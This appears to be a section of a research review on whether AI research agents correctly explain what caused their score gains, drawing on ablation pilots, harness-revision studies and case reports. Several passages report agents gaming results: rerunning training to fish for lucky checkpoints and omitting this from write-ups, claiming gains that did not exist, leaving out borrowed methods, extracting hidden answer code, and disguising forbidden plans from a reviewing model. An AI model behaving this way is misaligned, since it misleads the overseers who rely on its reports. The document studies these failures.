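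### Testing diagnoses against planted errors

The logs can't show whether o1's diagnoses were correct, because nobody knows the true causes of those failures. In a controlled experiment, Rong He created the causes. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. The same model then saw one of its failures with the correct answer, wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions. In one version, the instructions contained two harmful rules. One told the model to round the results of arithmetic to the nearest ten, and the other told it to write counts in words, which the grader marked as wrong. (A third planted rule had no effect, because the model ignored it.)

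| Original instructions | Shown failure repaired | Other failures repaired | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without planted rules | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points |
| With planted rules | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points |

These edits clearly targeted the failures that prompted them, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Without the planted rules, they still did more harm than good, so an agent can fix the failure it targets and leave the system worse. Most of the newly wrong answers had errors of form, such as exceeding the length limit, because many revisions had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. More lenient scoring roughly halved the loss.

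The diagnoses were poor even when the cause was in the text that the model was revising. In 18 failures caused by a planted rule, no diagnosis identified the rule as a mistake. The model came close in five of the six rounding cases, saying that the assistant had applied the rule where it wasn't called for. It then restricted the rule, which fixed the problem.

The model did much worse with the rule about counts. In six of 12 cases, it claimed that the assistant had broken the rule, but the assistant had answered "five", as the rule required, when the correct answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect, and two made the rule stricter. The prompt had asked the model to keep the rules on answer format, but this explains little of the failure, since only one of 11 revisions removed the effect after that request was changed. The samples and the model were small, and a single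 coder classified the diagnoses.

The errors fit Nisbett and Wilson's plausibility theory, because an assistant that disobeys its instructions is a more familiar failure than instructions that are wrong.

In a second experiment, with a plan written in advance, the editor tried to repair the same target failure after seeing either that failure or another from the same category of question. Seeing the target failure raised its repair rate by 20.0 points for Qwen3-4B (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

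Each model in the experiment also had to name the one part of its instructions, out of seven, that needed changing. Qwen3-4B picked the part for the failed question's category 63% of the time, and Phi-4-mini 66%. For Qwen3-4B, editing the part it had named raised accuracy on new questions by 2.7 points more than editing a randomly chosen part outside the failed question's category. Phi-4-mini showed no such benefit, although it had picked the matching part about as often.

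Larger models can also write harmful edits when they have the full evidence. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini-3.5-Flash read the complete record of an agent's failures on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and wrote patches for the agent's harness. The agent's success rate fell from 41.6% to 35.4%. Of the 39 patches that ran, 21 lowered the success rate, 12 raised it and six made no difference. The worst patch reduced the number of successes in a batch of ten tasks from seven to none. It forced the agent's next action based on a guess about which stage of the chore the agent had reached. In tasks with two objects, which the agent had previously handled correctly, it now put the first object down before collecting the second.

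Even locating a failure in a log is hard. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, on which the best method finds the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. In its own tests, the paper scores the diagnosis, the proposed change and the finished edit separately, because each can fail when the others succeed.

### When a useful edit shows no directedness

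An edit that repairs every failure equally has a directedness of zero, however useful it is. If one broken tool causes all 21 of a parent's failures, an agent that identifies and repairs the tool will fix the task it saw no more often than the rest. Something similar happened in a further experiment by Rong He, with an agent that answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs. Failures within a family of questions shared a cause, so seeing the target failure helped no more than seeing another from the same family (a difference of −0.8 points). Seeing failures from other families helped much less, so the evidence was guiding the edits, but a comparison within the family could not detect it.

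The Darwin Gödel Machine prompts for general improvements, so this objection partly applies to its results. It would fully explain them only if nearly all of a parent's failures had the same cause. Otherwise, an edit that removes the cause of the observed failure should repair that failure more often than it repairs the average failure.

Correct diagnoses might also have led to no improvement because editing the harness couldn't fix the cause. When a coding agent fails because the underlying model can't solve the problem, directedness will be near zero even if o1 understood the failure perfectly. In the main run, about 17% of failures had a recognizable sign of a harness problem, such as an empty answer. The rest may or may not have been fixable.

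The models are also old. The runs used o1 for diagnosis and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the code, and the controlled experiments used models with about four billion parameters. Current models may diagnose failures much better, but nobody has repeated the randomized test with them. To repeat it, a system that already stores the result of every task would only have to pick the failure at random and tally the outcomes.

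### Careful revisions that did not reliably help

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), which measured the results of revisions without grading the reasons for them. The study used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It compared the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one, under the same conditions and on tasks that played no part in the update. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents that learn from their own work, recommends this kind of comparison.

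Lehmann and Vahdati tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the nine combinations of model and effort level built a harness from scratch three times, which gave 27 separate development runs. In each run, the model played five games through its harness, received the code, logs, scores and costs, and revised the harness as it saw fit, then repeated the process once. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all three versions of the harness on 20 further games that the model never saw during development. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards completing levels in few moves compared with human players.

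After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the 20 other games. Scores on the other games rose in 15 of the 27 lines and fell in 12. An agent that reported its gain from the development games would, on average, have overstated the benefit on the other games threefold.

Some of these changes were noise. Ten evaluations of one unchanged harness scored between 43.4 and 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. But some large gains and losses held up when repeated. Lehmann and Vahdati did three new pairs of runs each for one line that had gained 33 points and one that had lost 15. The first gained 31 points on average and the second lost 17.

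GPT-5.6 Sol coded the records of all 54 revisions in two separate passes, without access to the later scores. In every case, the model making the revision had examined evidence about specific failures before editing, its changes addressed at least one problem that the evidence supported, and the new version passed basic tests of whether it ran. A supervisor using these checks would have approved all 54 revisions, including one that cut a harness's score on the new games from 27.9 to 6.8.

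The study couldn't test whether the quality of a diagnosis separates good revisions from bad ones, because the two coding passes often disagreed about how specific a diagnosis was. Their weighted kappa was 0.35, well below the minimum of 0.67 that Lehmann and Vahdati had set, so they left diagnosis out of the analysis. Human coders might agree more often, but no one has tested this.

The models could keep the old version if the evidence for a change was weak, but none ever did. Even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code. A mechanical rule of keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games would have raised the average gain on the new games from 2.8 to 4.5 points and reduced the number of lines of revision that got worse from 12 to five. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new data.

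The trial was short, with two revisions based on five games. GPT-6 Astra had little room to improve, since its harnesses ended with scores above 92, but the other models had plenty. At the higher reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 averaged 40 on the new games with its own revised harnesses and reached 100 on the same games with a harness developed with human guidance.

In the line that had gained 33 points, the second revision closely followed the evidence in the logs. Three development games had reached a limit of 100 decisions, which the model had set itself, and the harness kept storing text in a cache it rarely read. The model raised the limit to 120, removed the cache writes, and added descriptions of objects, a way to track animations and a memory of completed levels. The score on the new games rose from 29 to 54. Because the model made all these changes together, the result can't show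 how much the higher limit contributed, or whether the old limit had been hurting performance, as the model thought.

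## Agents' explanations compared with ablations of the finished work

Lehmann and Vahdati measured whether whole revisions helped, but did not remove individual changes to see which mattered. Two evaluations from autumn 2026 address that question more directly. In the first, research agents ran ablations of their own ideas. In the second, human reviewers examined the agents' submissions and transcripts to find out what had produced the scores.

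### Tasks built from pairs of papers

*RSI-Atlas* builds research tasks from published machine-learning papers. Typically, a later paper cites an earlier one and names a weakness in it. An agent receives the earlier method and a description of the weakness, and tries to improve on the method. In half of the tasks, the later paper's result is a reference that the agent never sees.

The pilot had 20 tasks from six areas. Two agents attempted each task: GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. An evaluator ignored the scores in the agents' reports and ran every submission itself. Of the 40 submissions, 24 beat the starting point, including two that did so only after the project's staff repaired the code.

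In four of the areas, the agents wrote code without being able to run it, so they could not do ablations. The direct evidence on self-attribution therefore comes from the other two areas. Five tasks were about density estimation, which means modeling how probable each possible data point is, using measurements from the physics experiment MiniBooNE. Three were about Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. In these eight tasks, the agents could test their ideas by running a limited number of jobs, up to 28 for a density task. Twelve of the 16 submissions in these two areas improved on the starting point.

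### Three explanations that failed their own ablation

For three of the 12 improvements, the agent's ablation contradicted its explanation.

In one density task, the starting model could only shift and stretch the data, which is called an affine transform. Opus 5 proposed a spline, a curve that can bend differently in different places. The error on unseen data, measured by negative log-likelihood, fell from 25.297 to 18.499. But when Opus 5 replaced the spline in its new model with an affine transform, the error was even lower. If the transform was the only difference between these two versions, the gain came from something they shared. One candidate is size, since the submitted model had 1.1 million parameters, almost ten times as many as the hidden reference.

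In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to speed up the reverse calculation that such a model uses to generate new data. It cut the time for a batch of 64 from 21.1 to 16.27 milliseconds. Its ablation, the same code without the proposed change, ran faster than the submission, so the change had apparently slowed the code and other edits had produced the speedup.

The third case involved a larger model whose reverse calculation has to solve equations numerically. GPT-6 Astra predicted that Newton's method, which uses the slope of a curve to move towards the solution, would be faster than bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing it. The time fell from 2.711 to 1.031 seconds, but Newton's method was no faster than bisection at the batch size used for scoring. This is a weaker contradiction than the other two, because Newton's method did not clearly do harm.

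All three agents stated the contradiction in their reports. GPT-6 Astra explicitly rejected its own claim in the second case.

Without the ablations, a reader would have had little reason to doubt any of these explanations. A spline can fit shapes that an affine transform cannot, textbooks present Newton's method as faster, and the scores had improved. Nisbett and Wilson's plausibility theory predicts this kind of mistake. The figure of 3 in 12 measures how often the ablations overturned the agents' ideas about the cause. It isn't the error rate of the finished reports, because these three reports included the correction.

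An ablation can also confirm an explanation. On the task of speeding up generation, Opus 5 changed the model to compute values together in blocks, which required 16 consecutive calls to a network. Without the shared blocks, the model needed 172 calls and took 10.9 times as long. The number of calls rose by nearly the same factor, 10.75, which supports both the reason Opus 5 gave for the speed-up and the claim that the blocks caused it. The submission took 3.56 milliseconds, so without the blocks it would take about 39 milliseconds, longer than the original model's 21.1. The blocks were therefore responsible for more than the whole gain, since the rest of the redesign slowed the model down.

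| Agent and main change | Score before and after | What the ablation found | What the report said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: spline transform | Error 25.297 → 18.499 | Affine version did better | Stated the contradiction |
| GPT-6 Astra: faster reverse calculation | 21.1 → 16.27 ms | Version without the change was faster | Stated the contradiction |
| GPT-6 Astra: Newton's method | 2.711 → 1.031 s | No predicted gain over bisection | Stated the contradiction |
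| Opus 5: shared blocks | 21.1 → 3.56 ms | 10.9 times slower without them | Credited the blocks |
| Opus 5: memory-saving engine | 484.7 → 56.1 MiB | Supported the explanation | Read the ablation backwards |

### What three cases out of twelve can show

Three failures out of 12 is 25%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 57.2%. This result is compatible with a failure rate of one in ten or one in two, but it is hard to reconcile with ablations almost always confirming the agents' explanations.

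Even this wide interval is valid only if the 12 improvements are independent draws from a larger population of research, and they are not. They come from seven tasks and two datasets, and all three contradictions were among the eight improvements on the density tasks. GPT-6 Astra had two contradictions in six improvements and Opus 5 had one in six, a difference far too small to rank the two agents.

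Some of the remaining nine explanations may be wrong. *RSI-Atlas* describes a supporting ablation for two of them, the shared blocks and the memory-saving engine, and gives no ablation result for the other seven. The agents also designed the ablations themselves, and a weak ablation could fail to expose a wrong explanation. On the other hand, the three contradictions could be less serious than they look. The paper gives scores for the submissions but not for the ablated versions, so readers can't tell whether the affine model was much better than the spline model or only slightly.

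These tests also apply only to the finished versions. The spline made Opus 5's large new model worse but might have improved the original model, for the same reason that removing a change can give a different result from adding it.

There is even less evidence for the disclosure rate. With three disclosures out of three, the same kind of interval includes true rates as low as 29%. Some other cases also suggest candid reporting, though the team did not count them systematically. Opus 5 reported that one of its compact density models had failed to meet the required quality margin. On a Cora task about deep networks, both agents' methods helped only with the first seed, and neither agent claimed that its method worked across seeds.

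Opus 5 also tested its own explanation when its task was to remove 60% of a language model's weights with as little damage as possible. It chose the weights to keep each layer's output close to the original, and said beforehand what result would show that this measure did not predict the model's performance. The errors within layers fell by 20.7%, as intended, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 10.705 to 12.416, which was the result Opus 5 had described. If it had reported only the smaller errors within layers, its explanation would have looked well supported.

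### Misread ablations and code that never ran

One report contained a wrong attribution even though the agent had the right evidence. On a Cora task about memory use, Opus 5 replaced the standard machine-learning library PyTorch with code built on two simpler numerical libraries. Peak memory fell from 484.7 to 56.1 MiB after a repair by the staff. The ablation supported Opus 5's explanation, but Opus 5 stated the result backwards in its report, and the staff corrected it. If this was the only misattribution the agents left uncorrected among the 12 improvements, the rate for finished reports is 8%, with an interval from 0.2% to 38%. The true rate may be higher, since seven of the explanations have no published ablation result.

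Explanations can also describe code that had no part in the result. For a vision model called Swin, Opus 5 wrote a kernel, a small program for the graphics processor, that was meant to save time by combining several operations. It added a safety check that would switch to the original code if the kernel gave wrong answers. The check had a bug and failed on every input, so the kernel never ran. The output was correct, but the speed was unchanged. Opus 5 could not run code on this task, so it had no way to notice. GPT-6 Astra's kernel for the same task ran and was about three times as fast as the original code.

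That failure was easy to spot because the speed did not change. A submission for another vision model, RepViT, shows that a similar failure can be harder to spot when the speed does improve. Opus 5 had merged several operations into one and written a custom kernel for the merged operation. In the first five evaluation runs, faults in the evaluator's software setup stopped the kernel from running, so the submission used its fallback code. It still scored between 85.9 and 86.6, equivalent under the scoring formula to a speed-up of about 7.1 to 7.5 times. After the staff fixed the setup, the kernel ran and the speed-up rose to 11.3 times.

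Because of the faults, the first result was an accidental ablation of the kernel. Most of the time saved came without the kernel, presumably from the merging, and the kernel then made the code about 50% faster. If the staff had accepted the first result, a reader could easily have credited its sevenfold speed-up to the kernel, which had not contributed to it.

In another case, the evaluator rejected a submission from Opus 5 because its explanation described a different model from the one that would have been scored. Opus 5 had used its validation data to select a setting of 0.45, and its diagnostics described that model, but the predictions it submitted used 0.15.

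### The claim record

*RSI-Atlas* concludes that later research needs a claim record alongside the confirmed score. The claim record states whether the agent's own controls support its explanation, and whether its method is new or follows the reference's. For the spline model, the score record would show that error fell to 18.499, and the claim record would add that the affine control did better. An agent continuing the work would then have a reason to try other approaches before more elaborate splines.

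The entry on novelty matters because six of the pilot's 24 improvements took the same route as the reference, and two of those six used the method of the hidden later paper. The agents may have remembered these methods from training, which the task rules allowed. An improvement based on a remembered method is real, but it shows that an agent can repeat known progress, so an explanation that calls the method a discovery would be misleading.

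An agent that uses a known method may not get the method's known effect. On a task of learning to classify images from only 40 labelled examples, GPT-6 Astra used a recipe similar to FixMatch, the reference method, which was hidden from the agent. Its accuracy rose from 23.88% to 34.23%, while FixMatch reached 92.99%. An explanation that credits the recipe for the improvement doesn't account for the gap between the two results.

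Someone also has to fill in the claim record. On the Cora tasks, 60 of the 100 points depended on 24 items of evidence, such as whether the agent had registered a plan and carried out an ablation. GPT-6 Astra was one of the contestants, and a separate copy of it judged these items. The team recommends judging by fixed rules where possible and otherwise using a model that is not under test. The judge did not affect the counts of improvements, which used only the measured scores.

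### A search for a new training method

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave agents a more open-ended task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from Epoch's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a technique as useful as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The first version uses the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

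Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They had to invent a new method of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and beat a strong existing baseline.

Neither agent's method came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of its score came from outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it had.

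The false gains arose because both agents, having made little progress, reran nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. According to the transcripts, both models knew that the reruns would make their results look better than they were, and went ahead. In Fable 5's own words, the aim was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well.

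Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both agents described their new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged the existing methods that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on.

Fable 5 had written down the purpose of the reruns, but a supervisor who read only the write-up would have credited the method. This differs from an honest error, such as when an agent has two scores and guesses wrongly which of three edits caused the change. More ablations would have exposed the weak mechanisms, but the agents' own records already contained the missing facts about the reruns.

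Owen and Bye say the agents' behaviour could reflect intentional cheating, confusion or a lack of coherence, and that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Leaving out the reruns would not count as a lie under the definition Ren and colleagues use, but it still led to the wrong conclusion about what had raised the score. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues also found that many agents left files unread and did not mention it.

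### Later models that had probably seen the answer

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Their task was easier because they could reproduce the method from their training data instead of inventing one, but they still did not fully solve it.

Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented one substantive change as its main novelty, but this change contributed little to the score. Of the InnovationEval cases, this one bears most directly on whether agents credit the right change. "Little" is harder to weigh than a numerical result from a rerun, such as the 10.9-fold slowdown in the *RSI-Atlas* pilot, but the agent clearly overstated the change's importance.

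GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO or any other earlier work, although it had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. Owen and Bye believe that memory produced most of the score. SDPO may well have caused the improvement, but without knowing where the idea came from, a reader would wrongly take the result as evidence that the agent can invent training methods.

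This evidence comes from a few models working on a single research problem, so it can't establish how often agents misattribute their gains. It does show that recent models sometimes omit facts that would change a reader's view of what caused an improvement, even when those facts appear in their transcripts.

### Why disclosure may have differed

The agents in the *RSI-Atlas* pilot disclosed the evidence against their explanations, while those in InnovationEval left out important weaknesses. Because the two evaluations differ in many ways, it is hard to tell what made one group more forthcoming, though some of the differences are more likely causes than others.

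One difference is what the agents had to record. In the Cora task on deep networks, an agent had to register a falsifiable idea before testing it, then train its proposal, an ablation and matched controls. If the result contradicts the agent's written prediction, the agent can't easily give a different account of what happened to a reader who has both. The InnovationEval agents had to deliver a novel technique that beat the baseline, which encourages them to organise their reports around the technique.

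The *RSI-Atlas* agents also had less to lose by being candid than the InnovationEval agents did. In all three *RSI-Atlas* contradictions, the score had improved whatever the reason, so the agent could drop its explanation and still succeed. The scoring of the density tasks hardly penalised a refuted idea. Opus 5's spline model received 97.85 points out of 100, slightly more than the 97.03 for its shared-block model, whose explanation the ablation had confirmed. An InnovationEval agent that said its mechanism did nothing would have been admitting that it had failed the assignment. This difference can't fully explain the agents' candour, because the *RSI-Atlas* agents also reported some outright failures, including the compact density model and the unsuccessful methods for deep networks.

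Agents also had less to gain from lucky runs in the *RSI-Atlas* pilot. For the density tasks, the evaluator retrained each submission from scratch on three fixed seeds, so a high score obtained by repeating runs would usually have disappeared. The agents had about 20 minutes of computing time per task, which left far less room for reruns than the 3,000 hours in InnovationEval.

The models were mostly different as well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models before and after release, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in a test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the prompts used in an evaluation can also influence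 the rate. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's omissions in InnovationEval may partly reflect a tendency of that model.

GPT-6 Astra reported two failed predictions in the *RSI-Atlas* pilot but left out the source of its method in InnovationEval. This suggests that the setting matters as well as the model. The comparison is loose, however, because admitting a failed ablation is different from citing a source, and *RSI-Atlas* does not report whether its agents acknowledged the known methods they used.

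That gap suggests that the evaluators could detect different problems. *RSI-Atlas* compared each claim with the ablation in the record, so it could catch a contradiction only where the agent had run the relevant test. Epoch AI's reviewers read transcripts and found reruns and borrowed ideas. Reading transcripts might also have revealed undisclosed weaknesses in the *RSI-Atlas* submissions.

Agents have disclosed errors without being required to run an ablation when others could check their work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories posted studies with their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own work before publishing it, although nobody had told them to. They made 32 such corrections, but we can't calculate a disclosure rate from that count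 because we don't know how many wrong claims they left uncorrected.

### The size of study that would settle the rate

*RSI-Atlas* describes no benchmark that has agents rank their changes by importance and scores the ranking against ablations. The benchmarks it reviews mostly measure other abilities. PaperBench has agents reproduce 20 published papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria, and RE-Bench has agents improve starting solutions to seven research-engineering problems.

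Estimating a failure rate near 25% to within five percentage points would take about 290 improvements, if they were independent. At the pilot's rate of 12 improvements from 16 submissions, agents would have to make roughly 385 submissions. Grading a full ranking takes more runs, because each change needs its own ablation. With four changes per improvement, that means running the complete version and four ablations for each, or about 1,450 versions in total, before any repeats to measure noise.

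A smaller study of about 70 improvements could still answer part of the question. Its margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in ten from one in two. The evaluator would have to choose the ablations and collect each agent's explanation before showing it the results. Asking the agent for a second explanation afterwards would distinguish wrong guesses about the cause from failures to report the evidence. The *RSI-Atlas* team plans to run each task several times per agent in its next version, with the tasks and scoring rules fixed in advance.

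## Case reports from long-running research agents

Until someone runs a study of that size, the remaining evidence comes from case reports by people who let agents work for days or weeks. These reports show what kinds of wrong explanation occur in real projects and which working habits accompany them. They can't show how often agents' explanations are wrong, because their writers chose which episodes to describe and did not test every explanation.

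### Credit based on the order of events

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. In the more expensive of two projects, Claude models rewrote the training code for a system that places related books close together. The score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to one they have already bought.

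Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work by hand, and the agents reached 6.90%. Along the way, the agents fine-tuned the text model, trained on harder examples, added a new attention mechanism and gave the model a profile of each book's neighbours in the purchase data. The engineers began with a Researcher agent, which proposes and writes the code. They later added a Code Fixer, which repairs bugs before a run starts, and a Criticizer, which suggests a new direction when progress stalls.

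| Agents at work | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| None (the engineers' version) | 3.79% |
| Researcher, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Researcher, rewriting the code | 4.17% |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% |

The largest gain that Chandran and colleagues credit to a single piece of advice came after the score had plateaued at 5.48%. The Criticizer concluded that the problem was the model's inputs, not its design, and recommended describing each book by the books that customers buy with it. The Researcher built these neighbour profiles, and the score rose to 5.98% within three experiments.

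The evidence for this credit is that the advice came after a plateau and was followed by a sudden rise. Two further tests would strengthen it. Retraining the final version without the neighbour profiles would show what the profiles contribute, and would take one run of 9 to 19 hours. Testing whether the Researcher needed the advice would take many more runs. Five attempts with it and five without, at three experiments each, would require 30, about half as many as the whole project used.

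The table has the same weakness, because each new agent joined later and started from better code. The Code Fixer appears to have added 1.31 points, although its job was only to repair bugs. On its first use, it corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have left an eight-GPU job running on a single GPU for more than ten hours. This is good evidence that the Code Fixer saved computing time, but it doesn't show how much of the later gain depended on it.

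The 6.90% in the last row is also flattering. Chandran and colleagues tested the final model on purchases from 11 dates, and this was the best result. The average was 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. If the earlier 5.98% came from a typical date, the experiments after it added about 0.2 points, not 0.9. In the results section, Chandran and colleagues present the sequence as establishing that the added agents caused the gain, but in the limitations section they call the evidence observational and accept that the growing number of experiments may have contributed.

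### Explanations written before the result

Long runs are expensive to repeat, but some projects could afford to examine the parts of their results separately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, producing 1,601 methods across all runs.

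Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and why it should work. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't adjust its reasons to fit the score. A second model compared the text with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the text left out an important detail. These rules make the agent's account of what it changed much more trustworthy, but they don't test whether the gain came from the mechanism the agent predicted.

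In the best method against deception, the agent trained a model to keep to its own honest answers under pressure. It planted a false statement in some training prompts and a true one in otherwise identical prompts, expecting the contrast to teach the model to respond to whether a statement was true instead of contradicting everything. It also added examples about following format instructions and restricted training to one part of the network. The method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, but what caused the improvement remains open.

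The agent described the contrast between true and false statements as its method's central mechanism. But the best proposal from a human researcher also trained the model on its own honest answers and differed mainly in its refinements, so that more basic idea may account for most of the improvement. An ablation would take little compute, since training takes about half an hour on one GPU. Removing four parts, one at a time, from each of ten winning methods would take about 20 hours of training, not counting repeats.

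The ablations in the paper's main text address broader questions. One restricted either the training objective or the data for a whole run, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more. Another removed parts of the agents' harness in runs on sycophancy. Without the forum where agents shared results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the initial literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had one run, and Chen and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The two baselines differ by 6.1 points, almost as much as the forum's apparent effect. If both measure the full harness in the same way, chance could explain that effect.

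The agents' methods grew more complex and scored higher as a run went on. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so the overall trend does not show that the added parts helped. Readers could misinterpret the Amazon table in the same way, because everything that came later looks like an improvement there too.

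For all ten behaviours, the highest-ranked method, tested as a whole recipe, beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 methods, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, much as the agents in InnovationEval did. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals, so even a description written in advance can mislead.

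### The right cause of a worthless gain

An agent can also correctly identify what raised a score when the higher score isn't an improvement. In Amazon's second project, an agent tuned a model that gives each book a code, so that similar books share the first parts of their codes and customers can browse them as a group. The score measured how alike the books in each group were. The agent found it could raise the score by making more codes available, which split the books into smaller groups. At the deeper levels of the codes, groups shrank to single books, and the hierarchy was useless for browsing.

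An ablation would have confirmed that the extra codes raised the score, but not that the score was the wrong measure. The engineers noticed the problem, restricted the number of levels and added further measures. Chandran and colleagues report that the agent never questioned its metric, even though no experiment in 15 runs met all three of the engineers' targets at once. The engineers concluded that the targets conflicted, and resolved the conflict with a separate processing step outside the model.

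The set-up partly explains this behaviour, because the agent could change the model but not the evaluation. In the first project, the Researcher agent did look beyond its score. While working on an unrelated experiment, it noticed that about 83% of books had no purchase links and were therefore missing from the system. Without being asked, it added a fallback that placed these books by their text, and coverage rose 5.8-fold. The cause of the increase is unusually clear, because the missing books could enter the system only through the fallback.

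### Criticisms the agents had already received

In a third project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing for experiments.

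One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Each agent could also send its finished paper for review to a subagent that saw only the paper and a review form. Kirgis and colleagues compared the last of these reviews with the experts' reviews.

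| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and unusually easy to separate |
| Personality | Counting typical words may be a circular way to measure a trait | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of wordiness |
| Personality | The training data are small and poorly justified | Training on a harmless tone could hardly have produced harmful actions |
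| Detector | A few failed signals can't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| Detector | The proposed method repeats earlier work | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |
| Detector | The validation is insufficient | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

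Several of these criticisms concern attribution. If an agent trains a model on cheerful text and then counts cheerful words, the count may rise because the model has copied the vocabulary, even if its personality hasn't changed. A new method can also win without being good if the agent's version of the rival method is weak. The personality agent found that its trained traits did not lead to harmful behaviour. David Africa, one of the expert reviewers, thought this was largely due to the small, improvised training sets, in which case the result would reflect the data rather than the traits.

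The agents therefore had most of the important objections before they finished, but they responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents failed to set priorities, because the reviews listed fatal problems beside many minor ones. In most of Fei and colleagues' 800 runs, agents similarly wrote down a critical flaw and left the conclusion unchanged. The recommender agents also failed to act on a known problem. Their instructions warned that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting, yet they tried it at least six times, arguing that the context had changed. This was reasonable in principle, because effects can depend on other changes, but the result was bad each time.

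Criticism sometimes corrected a false attribution. After a hostile review, the personality agent gave a rival technique the same training budget as its own. The apparent advantage of its own method disappeared, and the agent withdrew its main claim. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs, according to the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found no experiments or data that the agents had hidden or misrepresented in the final papers. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

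The match between the two sets of reviews is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and might have criticised a strong paper just as severely. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second test of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, had most of the same problems. That agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

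### Failed tests presented as proof

The detector paper concluded from a few failed signals that none could work. The same error was common in the twelve-week, 936-agent experiment described in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and colleagues. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, dates the preprint to 19 November 2026. According to Maier's account of the preprint, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

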